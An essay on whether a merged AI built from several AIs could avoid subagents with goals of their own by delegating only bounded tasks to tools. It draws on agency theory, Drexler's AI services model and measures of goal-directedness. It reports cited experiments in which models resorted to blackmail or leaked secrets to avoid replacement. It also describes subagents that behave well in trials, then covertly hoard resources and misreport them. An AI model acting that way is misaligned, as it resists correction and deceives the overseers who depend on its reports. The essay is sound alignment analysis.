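# Delegating only to tools: can a merged AI avoid subagents with goals of their own?

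## Merged AIs, delegation and agency costs

Two parties that could gain from working together can trade or merge. Trading partners stay separate, so they have to haggle and enforce contracts, and they miss good deals because each keeps some of what it knows to itself. Firms that merge avoid some of these problems, but the owners of a bigger firm depend on more managers and workers whose interests differ from their own. Since at least 2008, writers on advanced AI have asked how AI systems with goals of their own would weigh this choice, and some have concluded that merging would have far smaller drawbacks for AIs than for firms. A merged AI, in this sense, is a single system that several AIs build to pursue a weighted combination of their goals.

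A merged AI would still have to delegate work, probably a great deal of it. A part that receives a goal and chooses its own means may come to pursue something slightly different from the central system's goal, which would recreate a version of the conflict the merger was meant to avoid. One proposed solution is to delegate only narrow jobs, to systems with no aims beyond those jobs. How much this would help depends on how the merger works and how much is lost through delegation.

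### How two AIs could merge

In *trade or merge?*, a short message to a mailing list, the computer scientist Wei Dai (2008) described how two AIs could merge. They jointly build a third AI and give it a utility function (a rule that assigns every outcome a number, higher for better) that is a weighted average of their own. During construction, each checks that the new AI will pursue the agreed function. They then transfer all their information and physical assets to it.

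Suppose AI A cares mostly about telescopes, AI B cares mostly about medicines, and both have a claim on one large factory. If the factory makes only telescopes, A's utility is 10 and B's is 2. If it makes some of each, A's is 6 and B's is 8. A merged AI that gives A's utility function the weight w maximises w·U_A + (1 − w)·U_B. With equal weights, telescopes alone score 6 and mixed production scores 7, so the factory makes both. If A's weight is 0.7, the scores are 7.6 and 6.6, so it makes only telescopes. The choice switches at a weight of 0.6. If the two AIs would otherwise fight over the factory, and each expects a utility of 4 from the fight, both gain from a merger that leads to mixed production, but B will refuse any weight for A above 0.6. Because the weights determine what each AI gets from the merger, A and B have to agree on them beforehand. They also have to agree on a common scale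 for their utilities, because doubling all of A's numbers has the same effect as doubling A's weight relative to B's.

The case for adding utilities in this way rests on a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy does better for one party without doing worse for another. When the parties share the same beliefs about what each policy would lead to, a Pareto-optimal policy maximises some fixed weighted sum of their utilities.

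Dai soon found cases where the simple version fails. In one, from *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (2008), one AI gets 1 unit of utility if at least 60% of the universe becomes paperclips, and the other gets 1 unit if at least 60% becomes staples. A merged AI that maximises the sum will pursue whichever goal is slightly more likely to succeed, so the AI with the other goal will foresee this and refuse to merge. They could toss a coin to decide which successor to build, but a standard expected-utility maximiser never strictly prefers such a toss to both of its outcomes. In another case, the AIs want the same thing but disagree about the facts. Each is 90% sure of the combination of a locked safe, but they have different combinations in mind. The contents are worth 3, and a try costs a dollar, which would be worth 2 if used elsewhere. Separately, each AI would try its own combination,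 with an expected value of 2.7. A merged AI that averages their beliefs gives each combination a 45% chance, so it leaves the safe shut because a try has an expected value of 1.35, which is less than 2.

The problem of differing beliefs has a general solution. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, proved that a Pareto-optimal agent for parties with different beliefs must shift weight over time towards whichever party's predictions better fit the agent's observations. In their example, a robot divides a cake between Alice and Bob, who each get a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice is 90% sure that the cake is red, and Bob is 90% sure that it is green. If the robot gives the whole cake to whoever was right, each of them expects 27 beforehand, compared with 20 from an even split. A robot with fixed weights cannot follow that rule, because the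 colour of the cake doesn't affect either party's utility.

All this concerns what the merged AI should want. Delegation makes trouble even if A and B settle that perfectly.

### Why one AI still has many parts

Merging appealed to Dai because it seemed to avoid "perpetual agency costs", which a merged corporation continually incurs because it acts through people with interests of their own. The builders would need to verify the new AI only once. That is plausible for the AI they build and inspect, but it does not cover the systems that AI will later build, train or copy, and there are good reasons to expect many of them.

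Limited bandwidth is one reason a centre might delegate. A factory with ten thousand machines, each sending a thousand readings a second, produces ten million readings every second, and a centre with many factories could attend closely to very few of them. In research on human organisations, the number of subordinates one manager can effectively direct is called the span of control. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) applies the same idea to AI systems that direct other AI systems. A more capable centre would have a wider span, but it would presumably also have more to run.

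Distance matters too, however intelligent the AI is. A radio signal takes between about 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars, so a furnace there that relied on instructions from Earth would wait at least six minutes for each answer. Specialisation also helps with some work. A system trained only on metallurgy, for example, may run a foundry better than a generalist of the same size. The volume of work is an obstacle even when skill isn't. *AGIs as collectives* points out that whoever has a single artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system able to do most kinds of intellectual work) has strong incentives to copy it many times to get more done.

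### Agency costs in one factory

The standard economic account of the costs of delegation is *Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976). It defines an agency relationship as a contract under which a principal engages an agent to perform some service and delegates some decision-making authority to the agent. If both parties maximise their own utility, the agent will not always act in the principal's best interests. Agency costs are the sum of the principal's spending on monitoring, the agent's spending on bonding (guarantees of its own good conduct), and the residual loss, which is the value still lost after both have monitored and bonded as much as is worthwhile.

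Here the principal is the centre of the merged AI. Suppose the centre puts a subagent, a part that has a goal and is free to choose its means, in charge of the telescope factory, and gives it the goal of shipping as many working telescopes as possible. The centre really wants telescopes that last fifty years. This difference between the subagent's goal and the centre's can be called goal divergence.

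The centre can monitor the subagent by taking apart every hundredth telescope, and by capping the steel and electricity that the factory may draw. Jensen and Meckling count budget limits and operating rules as monitoring, along with observation. The subagent can bond itself, for instance by installing machine controllers that it cannot reprogram, or by setting aside finished telescopes for the centre to seize if a batch fails. Both monitoring and bonding use up resources. Even with both in place, the subagent may polish each mirror just well enough to pass inspection, and the telescopes that fail after thirty years as a result are the residual loss.

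Suppose the factory's full value to the centre is 100, and an unwatched subagent would lose 20 of it. If spending 6 on monitoring and 3 on bonding reduces the loss to 5, agency costs total 14. This leaves the centre with 86, compared with 80 without precautions and 100 if the subagent had wanted the right thing from the start. The centre could spend more on inspection, but past some point each extra unit spent reduces the loss by less than a unit.

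Part of Jensen and Meckling's theory concerns human managers who enjoy perquisites at the owners' expense. A factory subagent has no use for a larger office, but it might hoard more steel and computing power than the centre would approve, because spare capacity helps it hit its target. Jensen and Meckling also observe that a manager who cannot perfectly control the division heads below will lose some resources to them, so agency costs arise at every level of an organisation. Much the same applies to a subagent that appoints its own subagents. It faces the same problem as the centre, and the centre bears the losses from both layers.

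A subagent can also change after it is appointed. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), a theory of how to govern AI agents that act on their own initiative, stresses that an agent may go on learning after it receives its authority. Even a thorough and accurate check at the start can therefore go out of date.

### What the centre cannot see

The centre usually cannot see everything that a subagent knows and does, so it cannot correct each departure as it happens. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) explain why in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*. They consider a supervising AI that splits a task, assigns the pieces to other AI agents and combines their outputs. The supervisor sees those outputs, but it does not automatically see the material each agent worked from, its intermediate reasoning, or the computation inside its network.

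Two problems follow. Hidden information, which economists call adverse selection, concerns what an agent is like before it gets the job. A candidate to run the telescope factory might behave perfectly in trials because it wants the job, and show its real priorities only once it controls the furnaces. Hidden action, or moral hazard, concerns what the agent does afterwards. The subagent could divert steel to its own stockpile and report normal consumption. Rauba and colleagues argue that what AI safety researchers call scheming, the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, takes one of these forms, and that economists worked out the theory of both long ago.

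They illustrate hidden action with a gold mine. A miner who works hard finds $2,000 worth of gold with probability 2/3 and $500 worth otherwise; a miner who shirks has only a 1/3 chance of the larger find. The employer can see how much gold is found but not how hard the miner works. On a fixed wage the miner shirks, so the employer pays the lowest possible wage, which is zero, and expects $1,000. A $100 bonus for the larger find is enough to make hard work worthwhile, and it raises the employer's expected profit to about $1,433, which is the $1,500 expected from hard work minus the bonus's expected cost of about $67. The bonus works because the miner wants money. A merged AI could use this remedy only if a subagent wanted something the centre could grant or withhold, such as computing power, and a subagent like that already has interests of its own.

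Rauba and colleagues doubt that even a sufficiently advanced centre could simply watch everything. They point out that nobody can yet reliably read an AI's intentions from its internal states, and that today's language models can take in only a limited amount of text at once and tend to lose track of details in long inputs. These are limits of present systems, and a merged AI that designed its own subagents might know far more about how they work inside. They also argue that a principal that processed everything its agents processed would have little reason to delegate, which is true whatever the state of technology. This argument is right for work whose quality shows only in how the agent did it, but too strong for work that is easy to check. Tomašev and colleagues give mathematical proofs and formally verified code as examples of results that a delegator can accept without trusting whoever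 produced them, but a fifty-year telescope can't be checked so easily.

Rauba and colleagues point to experiments by Anthropic in which models from every developer in the study, at least in some cases, resorted to blackmail or leaked secrets when that was the only way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals. These were staged scenarios with humans in charge, so they show that such conduct is possible but are weak evidence of how often a merged AI would meet it in subagents it made itself. Tomašev and colleagues think that most present-day agents arguably have no hidden agenda, but note that an incompletely stated goal or a loophole in the measure of success can still produce bad results, as with the telescope subagent, which pursues the wrong target.

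### Loyal parts

Bureaucratic inefficiency and agency problems reduce the advantages of size in human organisations. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that an AI could avoid a good part of these losses, because its modules, unlike human workers, need not have preferences that diverge from those of the whole system. It would also have no disgruntled employees for a rival to bribe. Bostrom claimed only that this could happen. A merged AI's modules could avoid diverging preferences either by sharing the system's own preferences or by having none.

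Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, developed the first. Companies grow until their internal coordination costs, which rise faster than headcount, cancel the gains from size. Dai attributed most of these costs to differences in values, which lead to monitoring and auditing, costly displays of trustworthiness, and bargains that fail because each side withholds what it knows. For example, a monopolist cannot charge each customer just under what the product is worth to them, because customers would understate that value if asked. As a result, some sales that would benefit both sides never happen. Copies of one AGI with the same values would have no motive to understate anything, so they could believe each other's answers. Considering efficiency alone, Dai saw no reason why copies of a single AGI should not run an entire economy. The argument does not require explicit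 utility functions, so it also covers AIs that could not merge by adding their utility functions together.

Much depends on whether copies keep the same values once they do different work. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, had argued that software emulations of human brains would diverge after copying but might still form groups whose members were ready to sacrifice themselves for the whole. Dai thought that emulations face a trade-off which AGIs largely escape. An organisation that gives each task to the emulated person who is best at it ends up with staff who hold many different values, whereas a copy of an AGI can specialise and "probably still maintain value alignment" with the rest. But a copy that spends ten years learning to run a foundry on Mars is no longer quite a copy, and Dai offers no mechanism that would keep its values fixed as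 it changes in other ways.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised a different doubt in the comments on Dai's post. Shared values remove the coordination costs that come from differing values, but not those that come from information being hard to move or from parts being good at different things. At large companies, Shah had found the company's plan, so far as it had one, too big and complicated to understand easily, even though his goals did not differ from the company's. Similarly, a perfectly loyal factory subagent may use up the steel that a medicine plant on another continent will need next month, because nobody told it about the plant.

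Dai guessed that these costs were much smaller. Borrowing an idea from the economist Robin Hanson, Dai suggested that loyal divisions could run much like separate companies, under a chief executive who steps in only in the rare cases where joint action would help. By the end, Shah was more convinced that conflicts of interest hurt organisations significantly more than the other factors do. Dai kept some doubt, because Hanson had remarked that even perfectly matched values are compatible with quite poor coordination. Hanson had not said which other factors were to blame, and neither Dai nor Shah had measured anything. Distinguishing the costs of conflict from the other costs is more useful than deciding which are larger, because a rule that reduces conflict may do so by requiring more communication.

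### Parts with no goals

The other way to get loyal parts is to make parts with no preferences that could diverge from the centre's. A tool here is a system that performs a specified task and has no aims beyond it, and a task is bounded if it has a fixed result, limited resources and a fixed end. Tool-only delegation is the proposal that the centre of a merged AI should give bounded tasks to tools and never give a goal to a subagent. It borrows from the engineer Eric Drexler's model of comprehensive AI services, in which general intelligence comes from many task-focused systems, though Drexler's systems work for humans rather than for another AI. In the telescope factory, no subagent would be in charge. One tool would design a mirror to a given specification, another would schedule a week of furnace time, and the centre would decide what happens the following week.

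Does delegating only to tools remove goal divergence, or can divergent goals come back through the tools? How much do the centre's results and speed suffer when it makes every open-ended decision itself? If they do suffer, would a merged AI keep to the rule while its rivals delegate to agents?

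## What delegating only to tools means, and how a large project would run

A tool that schedules a week of furnace time and a subagent that runs the furnace may use much the same software. They differ in who has the goal and who chooses how to pursue it, and writers on AI have drawn that distinction in more than one way.

### Reporting a plan and carrying it out

The best-known version comes from Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell. In *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)* (2012), a critique of an organisation that worked on the risks of advanced AI, Karnofsky distinguished tools from agents by the instructions they follow. Both first calculate which action would maximise some parameter P, given an existing data set D. A tool then summarises the calculation for its user, giving the best action, its likely intermediate results, and other actions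 that would score well. An agent instead carries out the best action.

Google Maps is a tool in this sense. It scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one, and the driver can change the settings or ignore the route. Karnofsky granted that one could fit a utility function to the program's behaviour, as to any behaviour. But the program contains no instruction to make P large in the world, so nothing in it would lead it to trick the driver. It also works from a fixed data set. If more traffic data would improve the answer, the program can suggest what to collect and why, but somebody else decides whether to collect it.

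A later post, *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, reprinted the argument, and a reader there pointed out a problem with the first step. The program could calculate either what would happen if somebody took action A or what would happen if the program gave A as its answer. Suppose a program forecasts an electricity shortage in the north. Northern factories may then rush to fill their batteries and cause the shortage. A program that chooses its answers based on such effects is already acting through its readers, so the builder of a tool has to specify a calculation that ignores the effects of giving the answer.

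Karnofsky's tool mostly reports information. That is enough for a driver who needs directions, but a merged AI also has to do physical work, such as turning valves and melting steel. If its tools could only give advice, the centre would have to do all of that work itself.

### Services

The model in Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) covers systems that act as well as systems that answer questions. Drexler defines a service as a task that a system performs for a client, which may itself be a program. A merged AI can therefore be the client under this definition. The Alignment Forum's wiki entry on the model, *AI Services (CAIS)*, adds that a service delivers bounded results, using bounded resources, in bounded time.

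These limits restrict the system's task but not its knowledge. A translation program turns one string of characters into another. Broad knowledge of history, chemistry and human motives will improve its translations, but its job still ends with the last sentence. Similarly, a tool that forecasts electricity demand could have extensive knowledge of weather, industry and football schedules.

A service can still have an agent inside it, because a service is defined by what the client receives. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a talk with the same title as his later report, Drexler (2018) counted many useful services as agents with bounded goals, including self-driving cars. Tool-only delegation borrows Drexler's bounded tasks but is stricter, so a merged AI following it would have to reject some agents that Drexler would accept.

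### What a tool may have

Agency has at least four components: goals, implementation capacity (the ability to act in the world), situational awareness (an understanding of one's circumstances), and planning capacity (the ability to choose actions that serve one's goals in those circumstances). A person usually has all four, but people also divide them among themselves. Someone who wants a house supplies the goal, an architect does most of the planning, and a builder builds it.

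A tool may have any of these except goals. The centre keeps the goals and gives the tool a task description, which stops applying when the task ends. But a tool that can both plan freely and carry out its own plans is choosing its own means, so the centre has in effect appointed a subagent. A tool with wide planning capacity should therefore only report, and a tool that acts should follow a procedure the centre has approved.

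One job the centre might delegate is keeping a power grid stable. The frequency of the current falls when demand exceeds supply and rises when supply exceeds demand, and a large departure from the standard value (50 hertz in much of the world) can damage equipment or cause a blackout. The centre could delegate this job in at least five ways.

| Form of delegation | What the centre asks for | What the recipient decides | Capacities it uses | Allowed under tool-only delegation? |
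|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed instruction | Run gas turbine 3 at 200 megawatts from 18:00 to 20:00 | Nothing | Implementation | Yes |
| Question to answer | Which power stations should run tomorrow to meet demand most cheaply? | Which plans to report | Awareness, planning | Yes |
| Feedback controller with a set point | Until midnight, hold the frequency at 50 hertz by moving this turbine's valve | How far to move the valve, by a fixed rule | Implementation, a little awareness | Yes |
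| Subgoal for a limited period | Prevent blackouts in the north this week | The means | All three | No |
| Open-ended goal | Keep the grid stable | The means, and how far ahead to prepare | All three | No |

Tool-only delegation allows the controller but not the subgoal. The controller may move its valve thousands of times a day without consulting the centre, but the centre has approved the rule it follows, the valve's range and the hour at which the job ends. A subagent given the subgoal of preventing blackouts in the north could cut off a steelworks, stockpile batteries or drain power from the south, none of which the centre has approved. Adding a deadline to the subgoal is a natural compromise because it limits the harm, but the subagent still chooses the means.

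Self-driving vehicles are a borderline case between tools and subagents. Suppose the centre orders a lorry to take a transformer to a substation. The lorry picks its own route and decides when to brake, so Drexler would call it an agent. But if it can only steer, accelerate and brake on a given set of roads, it is more like the valve controller than a manager, and the centre could reasonably treat it as a tool. It is a subagent if it may also hire other lorries or reset traffic lights to arrive on time. The practical test is whether the centre fixed the list of permitted actions beforehand.

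### The objection that there is no sharp line

Many people doubt that such a test marks a real boundary. Drexler said in the talk that nobody has a sharp definition of an agent, and he described a spectrum from self-driving cars to systems with increasing ability to plan and act.

The boundary can also weaken gradually. In the comments on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a systems administrator described writing programs that answer a question, then letting them act with as little human input as possible once their answers prove reliable. The administrator called this a natural progression in automation, and said that only long experience and many errors had taught them to keep the resulting agents from making a mess. A merged AI could give its tools more power in the same way. Suppose a tool lists overloaded power lines, then starts recommending which ones to disconnect. After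 the centre has accepted a thousand recommendations without a change, it lets the tool disconnect the lines directly. After another thousand, it expands the list of what the tool may disconnect.

Another commenter there argued that calling a system a tool or an agent makes little difference to its safety, though the commenter did not completely deny that tools are safer. In this view, if someone gets the mathematics of a very advanced system wrong, the failure will look much the same whichever they meant to build, and getting it right is not much easier for a tool.

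The rule can be useful even without a natural boundary. The centre can write down which valves a system may move, how much steel it may use and when its permission ends, and it can refuse to extend these permissions. These limits are somewhat arbitrary, as speed limits are, but they can be enforced. However, a system that stays within them may still pursue something other than its task, and the centre would need some way to detect goals to find that out.

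### What measures of goal-directedness can settle

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, propose a test based on cause and effect. Roughly, an agent is a system that would change its behaviour if its actions had different effects. In their example, a mouse starts on the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right, but the ice is slippery, so it ends up on the side it chose only 75% of the time. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 90%, so the mouse gets it 70% of the time if it chooses right and 30% if it chooses left. If the experimenters move the cheese so that it is usually on the left, a mouse that learns of the change will start choosing left, so it is an agent. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

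Kenton and colleagues apply the test to a thermostat. If someone altered the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would carry on as before, so on its own it is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the change, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent. The same is true of the valve controller in the table. If an engineer reversed the valve, the controller would still open it as the frequency fell, making the shortage worse. Kenton and colleagues say much the same of most systems trained by reinforcement learning (learning from rewards), because the training process adapts but the finished program, once frozen, generally does not.

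This is partly encouraging for a merged AI. If the centre controls the design and training of its tools, their apparent purposes trace back to the centre, as the rule requires. But the test classifies systems by how well they adapt, not by how much they can do unsupervised. A planning tool that revises its advice when it is told that a line is down might count as an agent even if it can't operate a switch.

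In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) instead treat goal-directedness as a matter of degree. They measure how much better an observer can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues some goal, with whatever level of competence fits best, than by assuming that it chooses at random. Suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is to its left or right, and goes towards it 80% of the time. Assuming that the mouse chooses at random gives its choices an average log-probability of −0.69. Assuming that it wants the cheese gives −0.50 at best, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0.

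A valve controller that chooses only between opening and closing, and always gets it right, would also score 0.69 per decision when the goal is a steady frequency. So a device can get a top score for goal-directedness on the measure by MacDermott and colleagues and still fail the test by Kenton and colleagues. Both results can be right, because the measure captures how well a goal predicts behaviour, while the test is whether the behaviour would still serve the goal in new circumstances.

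A merged AI trying to certify its tools would run into several limits, most of which MacDermott and colleagues list. The score depends on which outcomes the tester thinks to measure. If a planning tool favours plans that keep its own data centre supplied, but the tester measures only costs and blackouts, the score may be misleadingly low, so a lack of evidence for a goal does not show that there is none. The score also describes behaviour only in the conditions tested, and two almost identical systems can get very different scores if one early choice leads them into different situations. Success at an easy task is weaker evidence of deliberate pursuit, so in a simulated world of 40 squares, the score for the intended goal fell as that goal became easier to reach. The calculation may also well be intractable for large systems.

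Testing tools one at a time could miss what they do together. Kenton and colleagues describe a common design in which a critic predicts how much reward each action will bring and an actor takes the action the critic rates highest. The actor only follows advice, and the critic only tries to predict accurately. Yet together they steer the world towards high rewards, and a diagram that treats the critic as the only agent would suggest that nothing in the system is trying to do so. A system would have a similar structure if a planning tool's top suggestion always went straight to an executing tool without a decision by the centre.

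Later work has added methods without removing these limits. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, score a system by how much more likely its behaviour is if generated in a more goal-directed way than in a less goal-directed one. MacDermott and colleagues had suggested that looking inside a network might one day reveal which outcomes it cares about, and *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines this approach with behavioural tests. It changes an agent's surroundings, gives it several goals at once, and probes its internal representations. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a scale of purpose from 0, for purely reactive behaviour, to 4, for self-directed agency that persists across contexts. On that scale, part of the evidence for a stable purpose is resistance to redirection, which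 a centre would especially want to keep out of its tools.

These measures would probably be most useful to a merged AI as warnings. If a scheduling tool's choices are easy to predict from its own supply of computing power, which was not part of its task, the centre has good reason to replace it. A low score is a much weaker reason to trust a tool.

### Designing a telescope with tools

Drexler describes how a set of tools could do engineering design, a job that seems to need an agent. A useful design system should understand what its client wants, model the world, form plans and argue for them, but these abilities also make people fear advanced AI. Drexler proposes splitting the work into stages. Suppose the client is the centre of the merged AI and wants a telescope that will work for fifty years.

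The process starts with an interface, which for human clients turns conversation, sketches and gestures into an informal description of the product. The centre can do without most of this, because it can write in whatever form its tools read. But it still has to turn its open-ended overall goal into a bounded task, in this case a brief for one telescope with a working life of fifty years, a desert site and at most 60 tonnes of steel. If a tool wrote the brief unaided, it would be deciding what the merged AI should want from the project, so the centre has to write the brief itself or at least approve it line by line.

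A specification tool takes the brief and returns exact objectives and constraints, such as the tolerances of the mirror and the range of temperatures that the motors must survive. Drexler expects the tool and the centre to go back and forth. The tool might return questions, such as whether a telescope still counts as working if it has lost a tenth of its brightness, or if someone has replaced its motors. The centre answers, and the project moves to the next step only once the centre accepts the specification. A separate tool could translate the specification back into an ordinary description for the centre to check against the brief.

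Tools then take the specification and repeatedly propose designs, simulate them and score them against the objectives and constraints. Drexler thinks real systems would be more specialised than this outline, since designing a circuit takes different methods from designing an aircraft frame. One tool might work on the mirror, another on the mount and a third on the electronics. Elsewhere in the report, Drexler recommends using several different proposers and several different critics, any one of which can expose a bad answer. Each would be a fixed copy with no memory of earlier jobs and would receive only the information relevant to its own job.

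The result is a shortlist. Suppose there are three designs to start with. The first lasts 50 years and uses 40 tonnes of steel, the second lasts 60 years and uses 55 tonnes, and the third lasts 50 years and uses 45 tonnes. A scoring tool can discard the third, because the first lasts as long and uses less steel. To rank the other two, it needs a value for steel relative to a year of operation. If a year is worth 2 and a tonne of steel is worth 1, the first design scores 60 and the second 65. If the medicine plants also need steel, so that a tonne is worth 2, the first scores 20 and the second 10. The value of steel depends on everything else the merged AI is doing, so this choice goes back to the centre.

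Drexler recommends offering options partly because people's preferences don't always reduce to a consistent utility function. A merged AI has such a function, and its centre might try to save time by giving the whole function to the design tool. That would turn a bounded search for a telescope into a search over everything the merged AI cares about. Supplying a price for steel for this job only would be safer, although the centre would then have to keep its prices up to date.

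Designs that pass screening and outperform their competitors go on to construction. The centre authorises the work, and the construction tools receive drawings, materials and a finishing date. New designs also enter a shared library, where later projects can reuse their parts. Much of the system's memory of past work is therefore kept in a store that the centre can inspect, and the tools need not accumulate it. Once the telescope is running, monitoring tools send back records of its performance, but nobody can be sure that it meets the fifty-year requirement until that time has passed.

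Another process, development, supplies all the others. Its tools combine advances in basic AI research with records from the field to produce better design tools. Drexler keeps development apart from use, so the design tool working on a mirror does not rewrite itself, and a new version goes into service only after testing. Karnofsky similarly suggested that a self-improvement process could stop after a set number of rounds and yield a new tool. If Kenton and colleagues are right that frozen programs get much of their purpose from the process that trained them, the centre should watch development most closely. The centre would decide what to train, on which data, how to test the result and whether to install it.

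Drexler gives two reasons why none of this need produce an agent. First, no component has the task of improving itself or of maximising a utility function over states of the world. Second, activity unrelated to the task uses time and computing power, so developers who select for efficiency will tend to remove it. The second argument is plausible for waste that developers can measure, but weaker for behaviour that uses almost no resources, or that improves the tool's score while harming the client. Drexler also points out that human engineers divide design work in much the same way, and that a single agent would have to do the same jobs internally, where they would be harder to inspect.

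### Medical research without one overall researcher

Research is a harder test, because nobody can specify a discovery in advance. Drexler uses an example from Nate Soares in which a superintelligent system is told to cure cancer without harming anyone. That instruction may not rule out stealing resources, building robotic laboratories at the expense of the biosphere, or kidnapping people for experiments.

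Drexler replies that cancer research can be assigned as many jobs rather than one. Developing even one new diagnostic test takes many skills, and human institutions already divide the work among people who develop techniques, run experiments, model biological systems, allocate money and review each other's proposals. AI systems could take over these tasks piece by piece. The client also wouldn't have to formally define human welfare. Translation programs work well although nobody has formally defined a good translation, and Drexler expects the same of many medical tasks.

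If the client is a merged AI, the work could start with a budget. The weights agreed at the merger determine how much medicines matter relative to telescopes, and the centre uses them to work out this year's spending. It then gives several proposal tools a description of the disease, the published results and a spending limit. They return research plans with estimated costs, benefits and risks. Reviewing tools, which the centre has had built separately, look for errors and risks that the plans omit. The centre reads the plans and the criticisms and decides which plans to fund.

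Suppose the centre funds a search for a drug that blocks a tumour protein. A modelling tool takes the protein's structure and a list of 10,000 compounds, and returns the 200 that seem most likely to bind to it. A laboratory tool takes those 200, a written protocol and a fixed stock of materials, works for three weeks and stops. An analysis tool that had no part in choosing the compounds processes the measurements, while a second laboratory repeats a random sample of the tests. If 6 compounds work, the centre receives the results with several suggestions for what to do next. It might pay for more chemistry, begin animal tests or drop the project. Even if another round is obviously worthwhile, the laboratory tool doesn't start one by itself, so progress has to wait for the centre.

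Drexler says spending, experiments on living subjects and clinical use call for strong human oversight. Here the centre would make those decisions. A tool that arranges a trial would receive a list of approved sources of volunteers, a maximum number of participants and conditions for stopping early. It could report that it had found too few volunteers, but it could not look for more by methods outside its instructions. People could then be kidnapped for the trial only if the centre decided to do it or the list was badly written. After approval, monitoring tools would report side effects, and the centre would decide whether to withdraw the drug.

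### Agency at the centre

In both projects the tools supply a lot of planning, knowledge and physical work, while the centre supplies the goals and makes the open-ended choices. The merged AI as a whole is still an agent, because delegating only to tools concentrates agency in the centre without removing it. Drexler argues that a system of AI services need not behave like one agent with one utility function, especially when the services compete. That is reasonable for an economy in which many people commission services for many purposes, but in a merged AI every service has the same client, and that client has a utility function. Competition between two design tools therefore only helps the centre achieve its goals.

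Of Drexler's arguments about human oversight, the one about keeping authority carries over well to a merged AI. Drexler expects senior human decision makers to keep making the strategic choices, because a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, and giving up control would bring growing risks for shrinking benefits. The centre of a merged AI has the same reasons to keep control, and it could probably compare far more options than a human committee. It can also approve fast responses in advance, as governments do in military planning. It could, for example, order a tool to disconnect certain factories whenever the grid's frequency drops below 49 hertz.

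The claim that oversight adds value to a design applies less strongly to the merged AI. People often discover what they want by looking at proposals, so consulting them improves the product. The merged AI settled its weights when it formed, so it has less to discover about its basic aims. It still has to work out what those aims imply for a particular telescope or drug, and a tool's questions about the specification could help with that.

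Drexler also proposes models that predict human approval and disapproval, which a design tool could use to identify options that people would reject. Developers could train such models on news, law, fiction and other records of human opinion. No such record exists of a newly merged AI's preferences. The centre could create one by judging very many sample cases. A tool trained on those judgments could then screen proposals, leaving only the doubtful ones for the centre to review. But any systematic error in that tool would affect every project it screened.

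In Drexler's medical example, the people who commission research answer to regulators, legislatures and citizens' groups, and patients and physicians make their own choices. Tool-only delegation provides no similar outside supervision for the centre of a merged AI. It protects only the centre, from its own parts. If the centre decided that kidnapping was worth the trouble, it could divide the work into bounded tasks as easily as it divides the design of a telescope.

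The AIs that merged benefit if the new AI delegates only to tools. The system they inspected while building it remains the only part with goals, so their inspection covers much more of what happens afterwards than it would if the new AI appointed subagents. The inspection doesn't cover later changes in that system. If its goal shifts as it learns, its tools will serve the new goal as well as they served the old one.

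## How divergent goals could return through the tools

If the centre delegates only bounded tasks, no part of the merged AI receives a goal that it could distort, but divergent goals might still appear. Tools built to meet different measures of success can undermine each other's work, a planning tool can recommend creating an agent, training can give a goal to a system that was never meant to have one, and a large collection of services may start to act like an agent. Most of these objections began as criticisms of Drexler's model, and some are weaker when the client is itself an AI.

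### Tools that spoil each other's work

Rohin Shah raised the most mundane of these problems in a 2019 comment on Dai's post about economies of scale. Copies of one AGI might share values, but Shah expected principal–agent problems between AI services that developers had optimised for different tasks. Dai agreed. Neither gave an example, and since principal–agent problems involve conflicts of interest, it may seem odd that services with no interests could have them.

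Suppose one tool in the telescope factory runs the furnace that casts mirror blanks, and another polishes them. The centre tried many versions of the furnace tool and kept the one that used the least energy per blank. Slow cooling uses 5 units of energy and leaves glass that takes 4 units to polish. Fast cooling uses only 3 units, but it leaves stresses in the glass that raise the polishing energy to 8. The furnace tool therefore cools fast, and the merged AI uses 11 units per mirror instead of 9, even though the tool has no goals of its own and does its task perfectly.

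The centre can fix this by subtracting 4 from the furnace tool's score for every blank it cools fast, to account for the extra polishing. Fast cooling then scores 7 and slow cooling 5. But the centre first has to find out that cooling affects polishing. A thousand tools make 499,500 pairs, any of which might interact.

Selection can also produce something like dishonesty. Suppose ten tools share a furnace that runs for 100 hours a week, and each needs 10 hours. Tools that request 13 hours miss fewer deadlines, so a centre that keeps the tools with the best records will end up with tools that request 13. The furnace then has room for only seven of them. The centre loses as much as it would if ten managers had padded their budgets, even though no tool has lied.

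Monitoring costs and residual loss therefore remain under tool-only delegation. The centre has to look for harmful interactions, and it will miss some. Bonding mostly disappears, because a tool has nothing to pledge and no reason to pledge it. Monitoring should also be easier than with subagents, because when the centre changes the charge for fast cooling, the furnace tool will not search for a way round it, at least until somebody trains it again.

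The centre can reduce these losses by separating estimates from allocations. One tool could forecast how long each job needs, and the centre could score it only on accuracy, so that padding would lower its score. Comparing tools also helps. Shah pointed out that the divisions of one giant firm survive or fail together, so the firm learns less than it would from watching independent companies fail. Dai replied that each division could keep its own profit-and-loss account. Shah accepted this, but had been imagining monopoly divisions, which the firm could not replace even if they were inefficient. A centre with only one furnace tool would be in the same position, so it has some reason to keep two.

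I would expect losses of this kind in any large system of tools.

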